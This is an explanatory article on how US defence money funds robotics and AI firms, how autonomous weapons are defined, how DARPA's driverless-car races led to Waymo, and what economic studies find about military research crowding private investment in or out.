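# Military robots and AI investment: what defence money buys, which civil products follow, and the dispute over weapons that choose their own targets

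## How military money reaches robotics companies, and what counts as an autonomous weapon

A military robot is an uncrewed aircraft, vehicle or vessel that armed forces use to scout, haul supplies, clear mines or attack. The most familiar kind is the drone, an aircraft that a pilot on the ground steers by radio. Software now does more of the steering, and in some weapons it can also pick the target. Defence ministries pay for much of this work through research grants, prototype contracts and bulk orders, and private investors invest in the same companies when they expect orders. Civil machines also use cameras, batteries and navigation software, so military money can help fund driverless cars, and hobbyists' spending on camera drones can help fund weapons.

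People disagree about whether military spending on robots and AI adds to civil innovation or uses up engineers and capital that civil firms need, and about whether a machine should ever decide whom to attack. Both arguments often get muddled because people use terms loosely. The path of military money to robotics companies is easiest to follow in the United States, which has the largest military budget and publishes a good deal about how it spends it.

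### From grant to bulk order

Suppose a company of twelve people makes a small drone that finds its own way along power lines to inspect them. An army officer sees it and wants something similar for scouting. The drone is "dual-use", meaning it has both civil and military uses.

A robotics company's first public money would probably come from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which Congress created in 1982. Federal agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on research by outside bodies must set aside 3.2% of it for small firms. In fiscal 2022 they committed $4.4 billion this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the programme's three phases. Phase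 I pays for testing whether an idea is feasible, and Phase II for building a prototype. Phase III is the move into actual use, which the firm must fund from outside the programme. Past recipients include iRobot, which later made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Shield AI, a venture-backed military drone company.

A robotics company might also sign an "other transaction agreement", a contract that Pentagon officials can write from scratch without following the standard federal purchasing rules, which can require a supplier to set up a special accounting system. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, found in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that Pentagon commitments under such agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. About half the prototype money from fiscal 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, groups of companies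 and universities that usually have a nonprofit manager, so a small firm might well get its contract from one of those managers. If the prototype works and the original award was competitive, the Pentagon can order production without holding a new competition.

Many companies that win prototype agreements never sell the finished product to the Pentagon. In fiscal 2024 the Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements and $2 billion to production agreements. The success rate can't be calculated from those sums, because the Pentagon can also buy the finished product under a standard contract, as ten of the eighteen weapon projects that GAO examined planned to do. The Pentagon does not systematically track those contracts, so it does not know what share of its prototypes leads to a purchase.

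The gap between prototype money and a purchase contract is called the "valley of death" because many firms run out of cash in it. The imagined company has a working drone that the army likes, but the first budget with room for it is two years away, and twelve salaries are due every month. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* lists two Air Force schemes, STRATFI and TACFI, meant to help firms through this gap.

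This is also the stage when private investors matter most. Some will have put in small sums earlier, but the company now needs a large sum to build a factory before the army pays for any drones. This money typically comes from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies in the hope that a few will grow very large.

An example with invented figures shows why an investor in a drone factory cares more about a credible promise of purchases than about another grant. Suppose the factory costs $10 million, and the army may order 20,000 drones on which the company would earn $1,500 each, or $30 million in all. An investor who puts the chance of the order at 20% expects to get back 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million, and declines. A further $1 million grant cuts the outlay to $9 million, which is still too much. If a senior officer writes the drone into the army's spending plan and the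 investor now puts the chance at 70%, the expected return rises to $21 million and the deal goes ahead. The investor needs the probability of the order to exceed the cost of the factory divided by the value of the order. The grant lowers that threshold from 33% to 30%, while the commitment raises the probability itself. Real investors also count civil sales and later orders, and a grant affects the probability somewhat by paying for tests that show whether the drone works. But as long as grants are small compared with the cost of factories, the promise will usually matter more.

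Congress seems to have reasoned similarly when it renewed the small-business programme in April 2026, after a six-month lapse. The new law allows "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million to firms that have already held a Phase II grant. The firm must match the award dollar for dollar. For Pentagon awards, a senior purchasing official must also commit to including the technology in a program objective memorandum, the multi-year spending plan that each military department draws up. Judging by the Congressional Research Service summary, these conditions have two weaknesses. The matching money may come from other federal offices, so an award may bring in no private money. Inclusion in a spending plan also doesn't guarantee a contract, because Congress still has to approve the money.

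Even a production contract can shrink. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, a commercial product that Microsoft had modified for soldiers. After technical trouble and delays, the Army cut the programme back and planned a new competition. The $21.9 billion was a maximum, and investors who treated it as a forecast would have greatly overestimated the agreement's value.

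The headset is an example of "spin-on", in which the military adopts a technology that companies developed for the civil market. In "spin-off", a technology that the military paid for becomes a civil product, as happened with the GPS satellite navigation in phones. Economists say that public spending "crowds in" private spending when it raises it, as when an army order persuades a fund to pay for the drone factory. Public spending "crowds out" private spending when it displaces it, as when military contractors hire so many robotics engineers that a maker of warehouse robots shelves a project. These effects are hard to tell apart. A fund that matches a government award may have intended to invest anyway, so the matching investment alone doesn't show that the award crowded it in.

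### Two kinds of money from Congress

Investors waiting for a military order depend on a vote in Congress, which now funds the American military by two routes. *Distinguishing Between Discretionary and Mandatory Spending* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that "discretionary" money comes from the appropriations acts Congress passes every year, while "mandatory" money comes from other laws. Most mandatory spending goes to standing programmes such as health care and income support, where a formula in the law fixes the amount. But Congress has lately used the same category to give the Pentagon large single sums, which, despite the name, it is not obliged to repeat.

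Congress can fund the military through a procedure called reconciliation. Both chambers adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending or tax law, and the resulting bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, whereas an appropriations bill in practice needs 60 of 100 votes. A party with narrow majorities in both chambers can therefore fund its military priorities alone. Republicans did this in July 2025 with a law that gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion, including $16.0 billion for bringing low-cost weapons into production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Funding in the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). The Pentagon has until the end of September 2029 to commit the money. The law came without the usual explanatory tables that tie each sum to a budget line, which makes it harder for Congress, and presumably for small suppliers, to see where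 the money will go.

Yearly defence money tends to reach drone companies late. The Pentagon has begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap law or a government shutdown, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. Under a stopgap, it may not start new programmes or speed up production unless Congress grants an exception. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on 3 December that the current stopgap would expire on 11 December with the full-year defence budget still unsettled. By then, a company whose drone was a new programme for 2027 had been waiting for more than two months.

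Once Congress passes mandatory funding, it stays available for years, but a party-line bill to provide it can fail, and majorities change. The Congressional Research Service found that the Pentagon's 2027 request put nearly all the money for Drone Dominance, its drone-buying initiative, in mandatory funding. Congress had not approved that money by mid-November, when *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) described a House plan with about a sixth of the sum that the White House wanted for defence as a whole. One-time funding also leaves investors unsure whether the Pentagon will buy a second batch of drones, which a factory usually needs.

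### Four things that budgets call autonomy

An order from the army could be for any of four quite different machines, and the budget heading will not show which. In the 2027 request, the heading "next-generation technology and autonomy" covers about $103 billion and, according to CSIS, includes low-cost autonomous systems, artificial intelligence and defences against hostile drones.

With remote control, a pilot watches the drone's camera feed and steers it the whole way by radio. If the enemy jams the radio, the drone is usually lost.

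The power-line drone could navigate without a pilot from the start. A person sets the destination, and the software holds the course, avoids trees and brings the machine home. This ability has the most obvious civil customers. The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons exclude unarmed platforms, so an unarmed drone of this kind may fall outside them even if it needs no human steering.

Terminal guidance covers the last stretch of an attack. For example, a drone pilot marks a truck on the screen, and after the radio link drops, software on the drone tracks the truck and steers into it. This resembles a "fire and forget" missile, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classes as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's scheme because an operator has picked the target.

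When a drone selects its own targets, a person gives it an area and a description, such as "armoured vehicles inside this square", and the drone searches, chooses a target and attacks it. Some loitering munitions, drones that circle until a target appears and then dive into it, can work this way.

Moving from terminal guidance to machine selection may take only a software update, because the camera and processor can stay the same. This is one reason outsiders have trouble checking what a given drone does. Some cases fall in between. If a person marks a truck that then drives behind a barn, the software might lock on to a different truck coming out the other side, and the drone would hit a truck that nobody chose. Engineers would call that a tracking error, but others might disagree.

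### Where the line for an autonomous weapon falls

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has switched it on, can select and attack targets without further human action. This is close to the Pentagon's wording. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, treats selection as the core of the definition. It separates these weapons from software that only advises a human commander, and from weapons that strike a target somebody chose beforehand. The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is, so a crude device that attacks anything hot within a kilometre would qualify. Advanced navigation does not make a weapon autonomous if it waits for a person to pick the target.

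There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon. The closest is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that meets in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It describes weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator, and includes those whose target parameters were set by a person. A weapon set to attack "armoured vehicles inside this square" would therefore still be autonomous. The American position is less clear on such cases, because the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category includes weapons that attack "specific target groups" chosen by an operator. A column of tanks that the operator can see on a screen is plainly such a group. Whether the term also covers any tank that turns up in the next hour seems to be a matter of interpretation, and the answer could determine whether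 the weapon counts as autonomous.

Soldiers and officials classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking targets. A human "in the loop" must approve each target before the weapon attacks. A human "on the loop" supervises a weapon that attacks by itself unless the person stops it. Ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles can work this way, since a sailor could hardly approve each shot in time. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon attacks and nobody can intervene.

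The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes weapons that a supervisor can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes it. This makes sense because a supervisor can stop an attack only if there is enough time to do so. One person watching one slow drone can intervene, but the same person watching forty fast ones may be unable to in practice. Approval in advance can also become a formality when an operator has a few seconds for each target and the system is nearly always right. Many governments therefore ask for "meaningful human control" over each use of force, though they define it differently.

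The imagined drone could go from inspecting power lines to scouting to serving as a weapon within two or three years. The same three questions apply to real cases, such as a prize race in a desert or a lawsuit over a software contract. What did the money buy, counting signed orders and delivered machines but not contract ceilings or budget requests? What civil use followed, and would it have come anyway? Who set limits on the weapon: a government through its own rules, a supplier through its contract, or a group of states through a treaty?

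## The DARPA Grand Challenge and the driverless car

Driverless taxis are the clearest example of a civil industry that grew out of military funding, though the military supplied only a small share of the money. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office that funds risky long-range research, ran three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. Engineers who had competed in them later built Google's driverless car, and that project became Waymo, which now sells rides in 15 American cities.

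### What Congress wanted and what DARPA offered

In the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2001, Congress set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The law's wording was "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle that a soldier steered by radio would presumably have counted. Congress had also allowed the Pentagon to award up to $10 million a year in cash prizes for research with military uses. DARPA offered its first prize for vehicles that drove themselves.

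DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains why the agency offered a prize. Only a few research groups worked on the problem, and their prototypes needed so much computation that they often moved very slowly. The Pentagon wanted vehicles that averaged at least 15 to 20 mph over a useful distance. DARPA hoped a prize would attract people who would never have applied for a defence contract, and the agency would pay only if somebody won. It also barred teams from using federal money, so the entrants and their sponsors bore the cost of failure.

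| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base, with traffic |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Finalists | 15 (two withdrew before the start) | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, four of them within the limit | 6 |
| Best result | Carnegie Mellon, 7.4 miles | Stanford, 6 h 53 min | Carnegie Mellon, 4 h 10 min |
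| Prizes paid | None of the $1 million on offer | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |

In the 2004 race, one vehicle went through a fence and could not get back, another stopped at a rock the size of a football, and a high school's entry hit a wall in the start area. In the second race, nineteen months later, 22 of the 23 starters went farther than any vehicle had in 2004. The fifth finisher, a military truck from the manufacturer Oshkosh, spent the night in the desert with its engine running and finished the next day, outside the time limit.

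The prize alone can't explain why so many people took part. Split evenly among the 23 finalists of 2005, $2 million is about $87,000 each, which would hardly have covered a vehicle, its sensors and a year of engineers' time. Stanford's sponsors included Volkswagen, Intel, the venture capital firm Mohr Davidow and Android, then a young phone software company. Some of them must have valued the publicity or the engineering. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 event, so the public cost, including the prize, was under $10 million.

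### How Stanley drove

Stanford's winning car, Stanley, was a diesel Volkswagen Touareg with five laser range finders and a colour camera on the roof, and six computers in the boot. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could cover the course, so the Stanford team treated the race as a software problem. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) describe the result in detail in *Stanley*.

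Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 points marking a corridor through the desert, with a width and a speed limit for each stretch. The file set the route, which left Stanley's software to find the road within the corridor, avoid obstacles and set a safe speed. The software estimated the car's position and tilt 100 times a second from satellite signals, motion sensors and the turning of the wheels.

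The lasers pointed down at the road ahead and measured the distance to thousands of points, which the software sorted into a grid of small squares seen from above. If two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 cm, the software marked the square as an obstacle. At first it marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked, because an error of less than half a degree in the estimated tilt could make flat road look like an obstacle.

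Thrun and his colleagues noticed that the false heights grew with the time between the two laser readings, because the estimate of the car's tilt drifted. They modelled the error as a bell curve whose variance rose in proportion to that time. A 20 cm step between two almost simultaneous readings was probably a rock, while the same step between readings a second apart might only mean the car had pitched. To set the thresholds, a person drove the car over clear ground, and the software counted the squares under the car as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. On separate test data, the share of good ground that the software wrongly marked as blocked fell from 12.6% to 0.002%.

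The lasers reliably detected obstacles only out to about 22 metres. A car at 25 mph covers that distance in two seconds, but the team reckoned it needed 35 mph to win, which cuts the time to 1.4 seconds. The camera had a range of 70 metres or more, but its images don't show directly which ground is safe, and the look of a desert road changes with the light, the surface and the dust on the lens.

The team used the lasers to supply the answer for nearby ground and the camera to extend it further:

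1. The software took a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had shown to be clear.
2. It worked out which pixels in the camera image showed that patch, and treated their colours as examples of drivable ground.
3. It summarised the colours as a few clusters, each with an average colour, a spread and a count of pixels.
4. It compared the rest of the image with those clusters. Pixels of a similar colour counted as drivable if they connected to the patch that the lasers had checked.
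5. With each new image it repeated the process, so the clusters changed with the road.

The pixel counts controlled how fast the clusters changed. When new pixels resembled an old cluster, the software averaged the two, weighting each by its count. If the old cluster had 900 pixels and the new group had 100, the average colour moved a tenth of the way towards the new group's. When the new colours matched nothing in memory, the software started a new cluster, replacing the one with the fewest pixels if memory was full. In a test, Stanley adjusted from pavement to grass in under a second.

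The team used Stanley's camera only to set the car's speed, not to steer, because safe grass could look like an obstacle from a distance. If the camera found no clear corridor out to 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph, at which it could rely on its lasers alone. Without the camera, Stanley would have had to stay at or below 25 mph throughout, and the team estimated that it would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes. The next car finished about 11 minutes behind Stanley's actual time, so the camera may well have decided the race.

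Steering was simpler. Ten times a second the software compared possible paths, some with gentle sideways shifts and some with sharp swerves, and chose the one with the lowest total penalty for hitting obstacles, leaving the corridor or straying from the middle of the road. To follow the path, it set the front wheels to the angle ψ + arctan(kx/u), where ψ is the angle between the car and the path, x is the distance from the path, u is the speed and k is a constant. The car steered back harder when it was further from the path and more gently when it was going faster. For small errors the distance from the path shrank roughly as e^(−kt), where t is time.

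Testing probably mattered as much as any of these methods. In December 2004 a person had to take over from Stanley about once a mile. By July 2005 this happened once every 20 miles, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event passed without a failure. Even so, the laser data stalled 17 times early in the race, and Stanley once swerved on an open lake bed to avoid an obstacle that did not exist.

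The desert course had no traffic. When Stanley caught up with a slower robot, officials stopped the other vehicle so that Stanley could pass it like a parked car. Stanley's software could not tell tall grass from rocks, and Thrun and his colleagues wrote that Stanley could not drive in traffic.

In DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, robots had to merge, park, take turns at junctions and obey California traffic law among other robots and cars with human drivers. This time DARPA also funded development, giving 11 of the teams up to $1 million each.

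### From the races to Waymo

Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, was working at Google by 2007, and in 2009 he started its driverless car project. He recruited Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning 2007 team, and Mike Montemerlo and Dmitri Dolgov from Stanford. Another early member, Anthony Levandowski, had entered a driverless motorcycle in the desert races. Google's parent company made the project a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and Dolgov later became its co-chief executive. Urmson left to help found Aurora, which makes driverless trucks.

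The most important component, a rotating lidar, came from the subwoofer maker Velodyne. Lidar measures distance with laser light. Velodyne's owner, David Hall, entered the 2005 race as Team DAD with a lidar that had 64 lasers and covered the full circle around the vehicle. His truck went only 26 miles. DARPA told Congress that the team was looking for military customers, but much of the early demand came from people building driverless cars. Five of the six finishers in 2007 used Velodyne's lidar, and so did Google's first cars. Ford and the Chinese search company Baidu invested $150 million in Velodyne in 2016. Cheaper rivals then caught up, and in 2023 Velodyne merged with a competitor, Ouster. In 2024 the Pentagon put one of the strongest of those rivals, the Chinese company Hesai, on a list of companies that it links to China's military.

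Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its cars had passed 300 million autonomous miles (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). State data show 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, though the cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

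Waymo still seems to lose a great deal of money. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other businesses, so these figures don't show Waymo's own loss.

### Bomb-disposal robots, vacuum cleaners and a robot dog

Three roboticists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded iRobot in 1990. DARPA money helped it develop PackBot, a small tracked robot that soldiers used in Afghanistan and Iraq to inspect caves and roadside bombs. In 2002 the company launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which has sold tens of millions of units. The two products are less closely linked than people often suggest. iRobot has connected Roomba's way of covering a floor to its earlier work on mine-hunting robots, but it had also worked on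 floor cleaners for the household-products company S.C. Johnson and on toys for Hasbro. Military contracts probably did more to keep the company in business until it had a consumer product than to supply that product's design.

In 2016 iRobot sold its military robot business to an investment firm for at most $45 million. Three years later the sensor maker FLIR bought it for $385 million. iRobot's consumer business faced cheaper Chinese competitors. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in 2022 but dropped the deal in January 2024 when European regulators objected. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy under a plan that gave ownership to Picea, the Chinese company that made its vacuum cleaners.

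Boston Dynamics, which Marc Raibert started in 1992 to build on his research at MIT, depended more directly on the military. DARPA paid for BigDog, a four-legged robot from 2005 that could carry a soldier's load over rough ground. The Marine Corps tested a larger successor but shelved it in 2015, partly because its petrol engine was too loud for patrols. Google bought the company in 2013 and sold it to the Japanese investor SoftBank, and the carmaker Hyundai took control in 2021 at a valuation of $1.1 billion. The company's electric robot dog, Spot, went on general sale in 2020 for $74,500, mostly for inspecting factories and power plants. Boston Dynamics has since joined other robot makers in a pledge not to arm such machines.

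BigDog and Spot are 15 years apart. By the time Spot went on sale, Google and then SoftBank had paid for Boston Dynamics' work. Both were buying a team that knew how to make a machine walk, rather than a finished military product. Google got something similar when it hired from the DARPA races.

### Would driverless cars have come anyway?

Private money followed slowly after Stanley won the 2005 race. Google began funding driverless cars a little over three years later, and Waymo took its first outside investment, $2.25 billion, in March 2020, more than 14 years after the win. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion, about 1,600 times what DARPA spent on the race. This ratio is a poor measure of what the prize achieved, because Google's advertising profits had paid for the years in between and investors in 2026 were buying a working taxi service.

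In its report on the 2004 race, DARPA said that without the prize, much progress was doubtful unless someone made a substantial new investment. The agency was asking to hold a second race, so it had a reason to think so. The counterargument is that driverless cars already existed. In 1995 a Mercedes from Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove most of the way to Denmark and back by itself, with a person ready to take over, and Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a car that did nearly all of its own steering. Carmakers were also developing automatic braking and cruise control, and computers were getting cheaper regardless of what DARPA did.

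But Carnegie Mellon's earlier cars had also depended on DARPA money, which began in the 1980s, so taking away the prizes is a much smaller change than taking away military money altogether. Driverless taxis would probably still have appeared without the prizes, some years later and perhaps from a carmaker, but without the two decades of DARPA grants before them there might have been no American teams ready to enter. The races seem to have drawn in private effort, since more than 1,000 people on the 43 semi-finalist teams of 2005 gave up their own time, and it is hard to name a civil project that suffered for it. One case can't show how often this happens, so economists compare many firms that won military research money with similar firms that did not.

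Congress had asked for a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and they came nowhere near that. Oshkosh did move its race technology into an Army supply truck within months, and by 2014 it had developed a driverless vehicle for the Marine Corps (DARPA 2014).

### Driverless-car firms sell to armies

Some of the technology has since gone back to the military. Torc Robotics, which helped build Virginia Tech's 2007 entry, worked on Marine Corps vehicles before the truckmaker Daimler bought a majority stake in 2019 to develop driverless freight trucks. Kodiak was co-founded in 2018 by Don Burnette, who had worked on Google's car, to automate long-distance trucking. In December 2022 the company won a two-year Army contract worth $49.9 million to adapt its software for scouting vehicles. Applied Intuition began by selling simulation software to carmakers and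 now also sells to the Pentagon. In 2025 it bought EpiSci, which develops autonomy software for military aircraft.

These sales are spin-on, and they are cheap for the Army because freight customers and carmakers have already paid for much of the software. But robotaxi companies concentrate on lanes, traffic lights and pedestrians, while an army needs vehicles that can cross a field with no road and no reliable satellite signal. In 2021 DARPA started RACER, a programme for fast off-road driving. The first teams included Carnegie Mellon, whose car had got stuck on a bank of earth at mile 7.4 of the 2004 Grand Challenge.

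## What happens to firms that win military research money

Firms that win military research money often raise private money afterwards, but investors might have backed them anyway. The US Air Force scored every application for its small-business research grants and kept most of the scores, so winners can be compared with similar firms that were turned down.

### The Air Force's open competitions

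The grants come from the SBIR programme, and for decades the Air Force used it to ask for specific products. One competition invited firms to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". Critics complained of "SBIR mills", firms that relied on one grant after another and rarely sold anything to the military or anyone else. In May 2018 the Air Force added "open" competitions, in which a firm could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need. It kept running conventional competitions alongside them.

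A Phase I award in an open competition paid about $50,000 for three months of work, compared with about $150,000 for nine months in a conventional one. Firms that won open awards used the money to find out whether their product, often one they were already developing for civil customers, could be useful to the Air Force and whether a unit might buy it, and submitted a report at the end.

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, used the application scores to measure the effect of each kind of award. Officials separately marked each application on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force added up the marks and funded applications from the top until the money ran out. Firms just above and just below the cutoff were probably about equally good, so chance largely determined which of them got an award. Suppose that three years later, 20 of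 every 100 firms just above the cutoff have raised venture capital, compared with 8 of every 100 just below it. The award probably caused the 12-point gap. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

The method fails if someone can push a favoured firm's score above the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no unusual bunching of firms just above it. Scores for the same application also varied a good deal, which made it hard for any one official to control the total.

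The main comparison covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won a grant from the programme. The table shows how winning affected what a firm had achieved by January 2023.

| Outcome | Average for all applicants | Effect of a conventional award | Effect of an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract over $50,000 outside the grant programme | 16.6% | −8.6 points | +11.4 points |
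| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| At least one patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| A patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| At least two small-business awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

A conventional award helped a firm win more grants and, as far as anyone can tell, did nothing else for it. An open award raised the chance of venture capital by more than the average applicant's whole chance of getting any. (The paper's introduction and a summary for general readers, Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, both put this effect at 178% of the average. The figures in the table give about 128%.)

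The direction of these results is much more certain than their size. The gap between open and conventional awards in raising venture capital is 12.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 24. Using all 21,365 applications since 2003 gives a gap of 10.8 points and a narrower interval, from 5 to 16.

One hundred open awards cost $5 million and, if the main estimate is right, led about 12 more firms to raise venture capital, or roughly $420,000 for each extra firm. The true cost is higher because some winners went on to Phase II awards, which averaged about $830,000.

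### Why a small award might matter so much

Nearly 10% of applicants to the open competitions already had venture capital, compared with 2% in the conventional competitions, and more of them came from places like Silicon Valley. So the Air Force may simply have found better applicants, and the format of the competition may have made no difference.

To check this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition and later to an open one. Among these firms, winning an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 16 percentage points and of a patent by about 11. The effect on venture capital fell to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for firms' age, size and technology. In the main sample, the extra venture capital went almost entirely to firms less than about four years old. The open format therefore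 seems to help many kinds of firm sell to the military, while its effect on venture capital seems to depend on attracting the young companies that venture funds invest in.

Their explanation starts from an argument by the economists Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca that a military research contract carries an unspoken promise of later purchases. A start-up with an open award can show investors that a very large customer is interested in a product the start-up was going to build anyway. The Air Force learns about products it did not know existed. In the earlier example of the drone factory, too, a grant mattered less than the chance of an order.

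Several other results suggest that the cash itself mattered little. Conventional awards were three times as large and had no comparable effect. Raising the open award from $50,000 to $75,000 in one Air Force round made no noticeable difference. Winning a Phase II award had no detectable effect either, although the prospect of one may have helped persuade investors after Phase I.

Anduril, a weapons company founded in 2017, won its first federal contract in an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. It already had venture capital backing, so that first contract may have helped it less than the timing suggests.

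The cut-off method compares winners with losers, so it can't separate new private investment from investment that the award only redirects. If a venture fund with $10 million to invest picks the winner instead of the loser, the study counts that as an effect of the award, although total private investment has not changed. Two of the researchers were also close to the programme they evaluated. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell held an unpaid government post in order to do the research. Such ties were probably the only way to obtain the losers' scores.

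Small firms are also atypical of military research. In 1976 the largest American contractors and the firms they later bought produced about 15% more innovation than comparable civil firms, but by 2019 they produced between 15% and 40% less, according to Microeconomic Insights, which counted patents and weighted them by how often later patents cited them. The large contractors receive roughly a third of the Pentagon's contract money, and the evidence from the open awards doesn't show that giving them more would produce civil technology.

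In 2022, without waiting for more evidence, Congress required every part of the Pentagon with a small-business research programme to hold at least one open competition a year.

### Research spending across whole industries

Economists have to look beyond single firms to find out whether public money adds to total private research. In *The intellectual spoils of war?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023) used data on industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on individual firms in France to test whether private research spending rose after government research spending did.

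The effect of public money is hard to measure because governments choose which industries to fund. If officials back industries that are already growing, private research will rise afterwards whether or not the public money helped, and if they rescue struggling ones, the money will look useless even if it helped.

Defence budgets often change for reasons unrelated to any industry's prospects. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* gives the example of American rivalry with the Soviet Union, which led to a huge expansion of space research. Moretti and colleagues therefore worked out how much defence research money each industry could expect when its country's defence research budget changed, and used only that predicted change to estimate the effect on private research. A rise in the defence budget brings far more money to aircraft makers than to food companies, so if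 private research then grows faster among aircraft makers, defence money is the likely cause.

They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. Suppose the firms in an industry spend $500 million a year of their own money on research and the government spends $200 million. If the government adds 10%, or $20 million, firms add $25 million to $30 million, or $1.25 to $1.50 for each extra public dollar. Total research grows from $700 million to between $745 million and $750 million. If crowding out were complete, firms would instead cut their own spending by $20 million and the total would stay at $700 million.

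The return on a public dollar depends heavily on who was paying before:

private dollars per public dollar = 0.5 to 0.6 × (private research ÷ public research)

In an industry where the government already spends $900 million on research and firms spend $100 million, another $90 million of public money would attract only $5 million or $6 million from firms, about six cents on the dollar. If firms were spending $5 billion on driverless cars and the military $50 million, the same formula would have each extra military dollar attract at least $50, which is implausible. The estimate is an average over industries that mostly had substantial public funding, so it should not be applied to a field where the military pays for 1% of the research.

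Private research can also be military, since a missile maker's own spending on its next missile presumably counts as private. Two other findings make the result more encouraging. The extra private research raised productivity, and when one country's government spent more on research in an industry, private research in that industry rose in other countries too.

### Chinese police video and commercial software

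Governments can give firms data as well as money. A firm that trains facial-recognition software needs video of many faces from many angles, and in China the police have more of it than anyone. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether firms that got access to such video through police contracts went on to make more software for civil customers. The study covers police contracts rather than military ones, but it is the best measurement of an effect that could matter for military AI.

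Their argument rests on a difference between data and engineers. A firm can use the same video, or an algorithm trained on it, for both the police and a chain of shops. An engineer who spends the week on police software can't spend it on shop software. They express the effect of extra government data, g, on commercial software, q, like this:

Δq/Δg = ∂q/∂g + (∂q/∂p)(Δp/Δg) + (∂q/∂s)(Δs/Δg) + (∂q/∂n)(Δn/Δg)

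The term ∂q/∂g is the direct benefit of having the data. The term with p covers the firm's private data, which it may stop collecting once it has the government's. The term with s covers tools the firm can reuse, such as software for storing large amounts of video, which usually help. The term with n covers engineers and equipment, and it is negative if police work pulls them away from commercial products. In theory, the total can be positive or negative.

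Beraja and colleagues collected almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them with 7,837 facial-recognition firms. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The researchers called a police contract "data-rich" if the local authorities had bought more surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They then counted the software products each firm registered with the government before and after its first police contract.

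Three years after a data-rich contract, firms had released about 1.9 more commercial products than they would have with a data-scarce one, an increase of 20% on the level before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more products for government customers. The rise in both suggests that police work did not leave the commercial side short of engineers.

Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had already released more software, about 27 products on average against 21. The comparison allows for this by tracking changes within each firm, and the two groups' releases followed similar trends before the contracts. Stronger firms may still have been about to release software faster anyway, but controlling for their age, funding and earlier output barely changed the result.

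I would worry more about the outcome measure.

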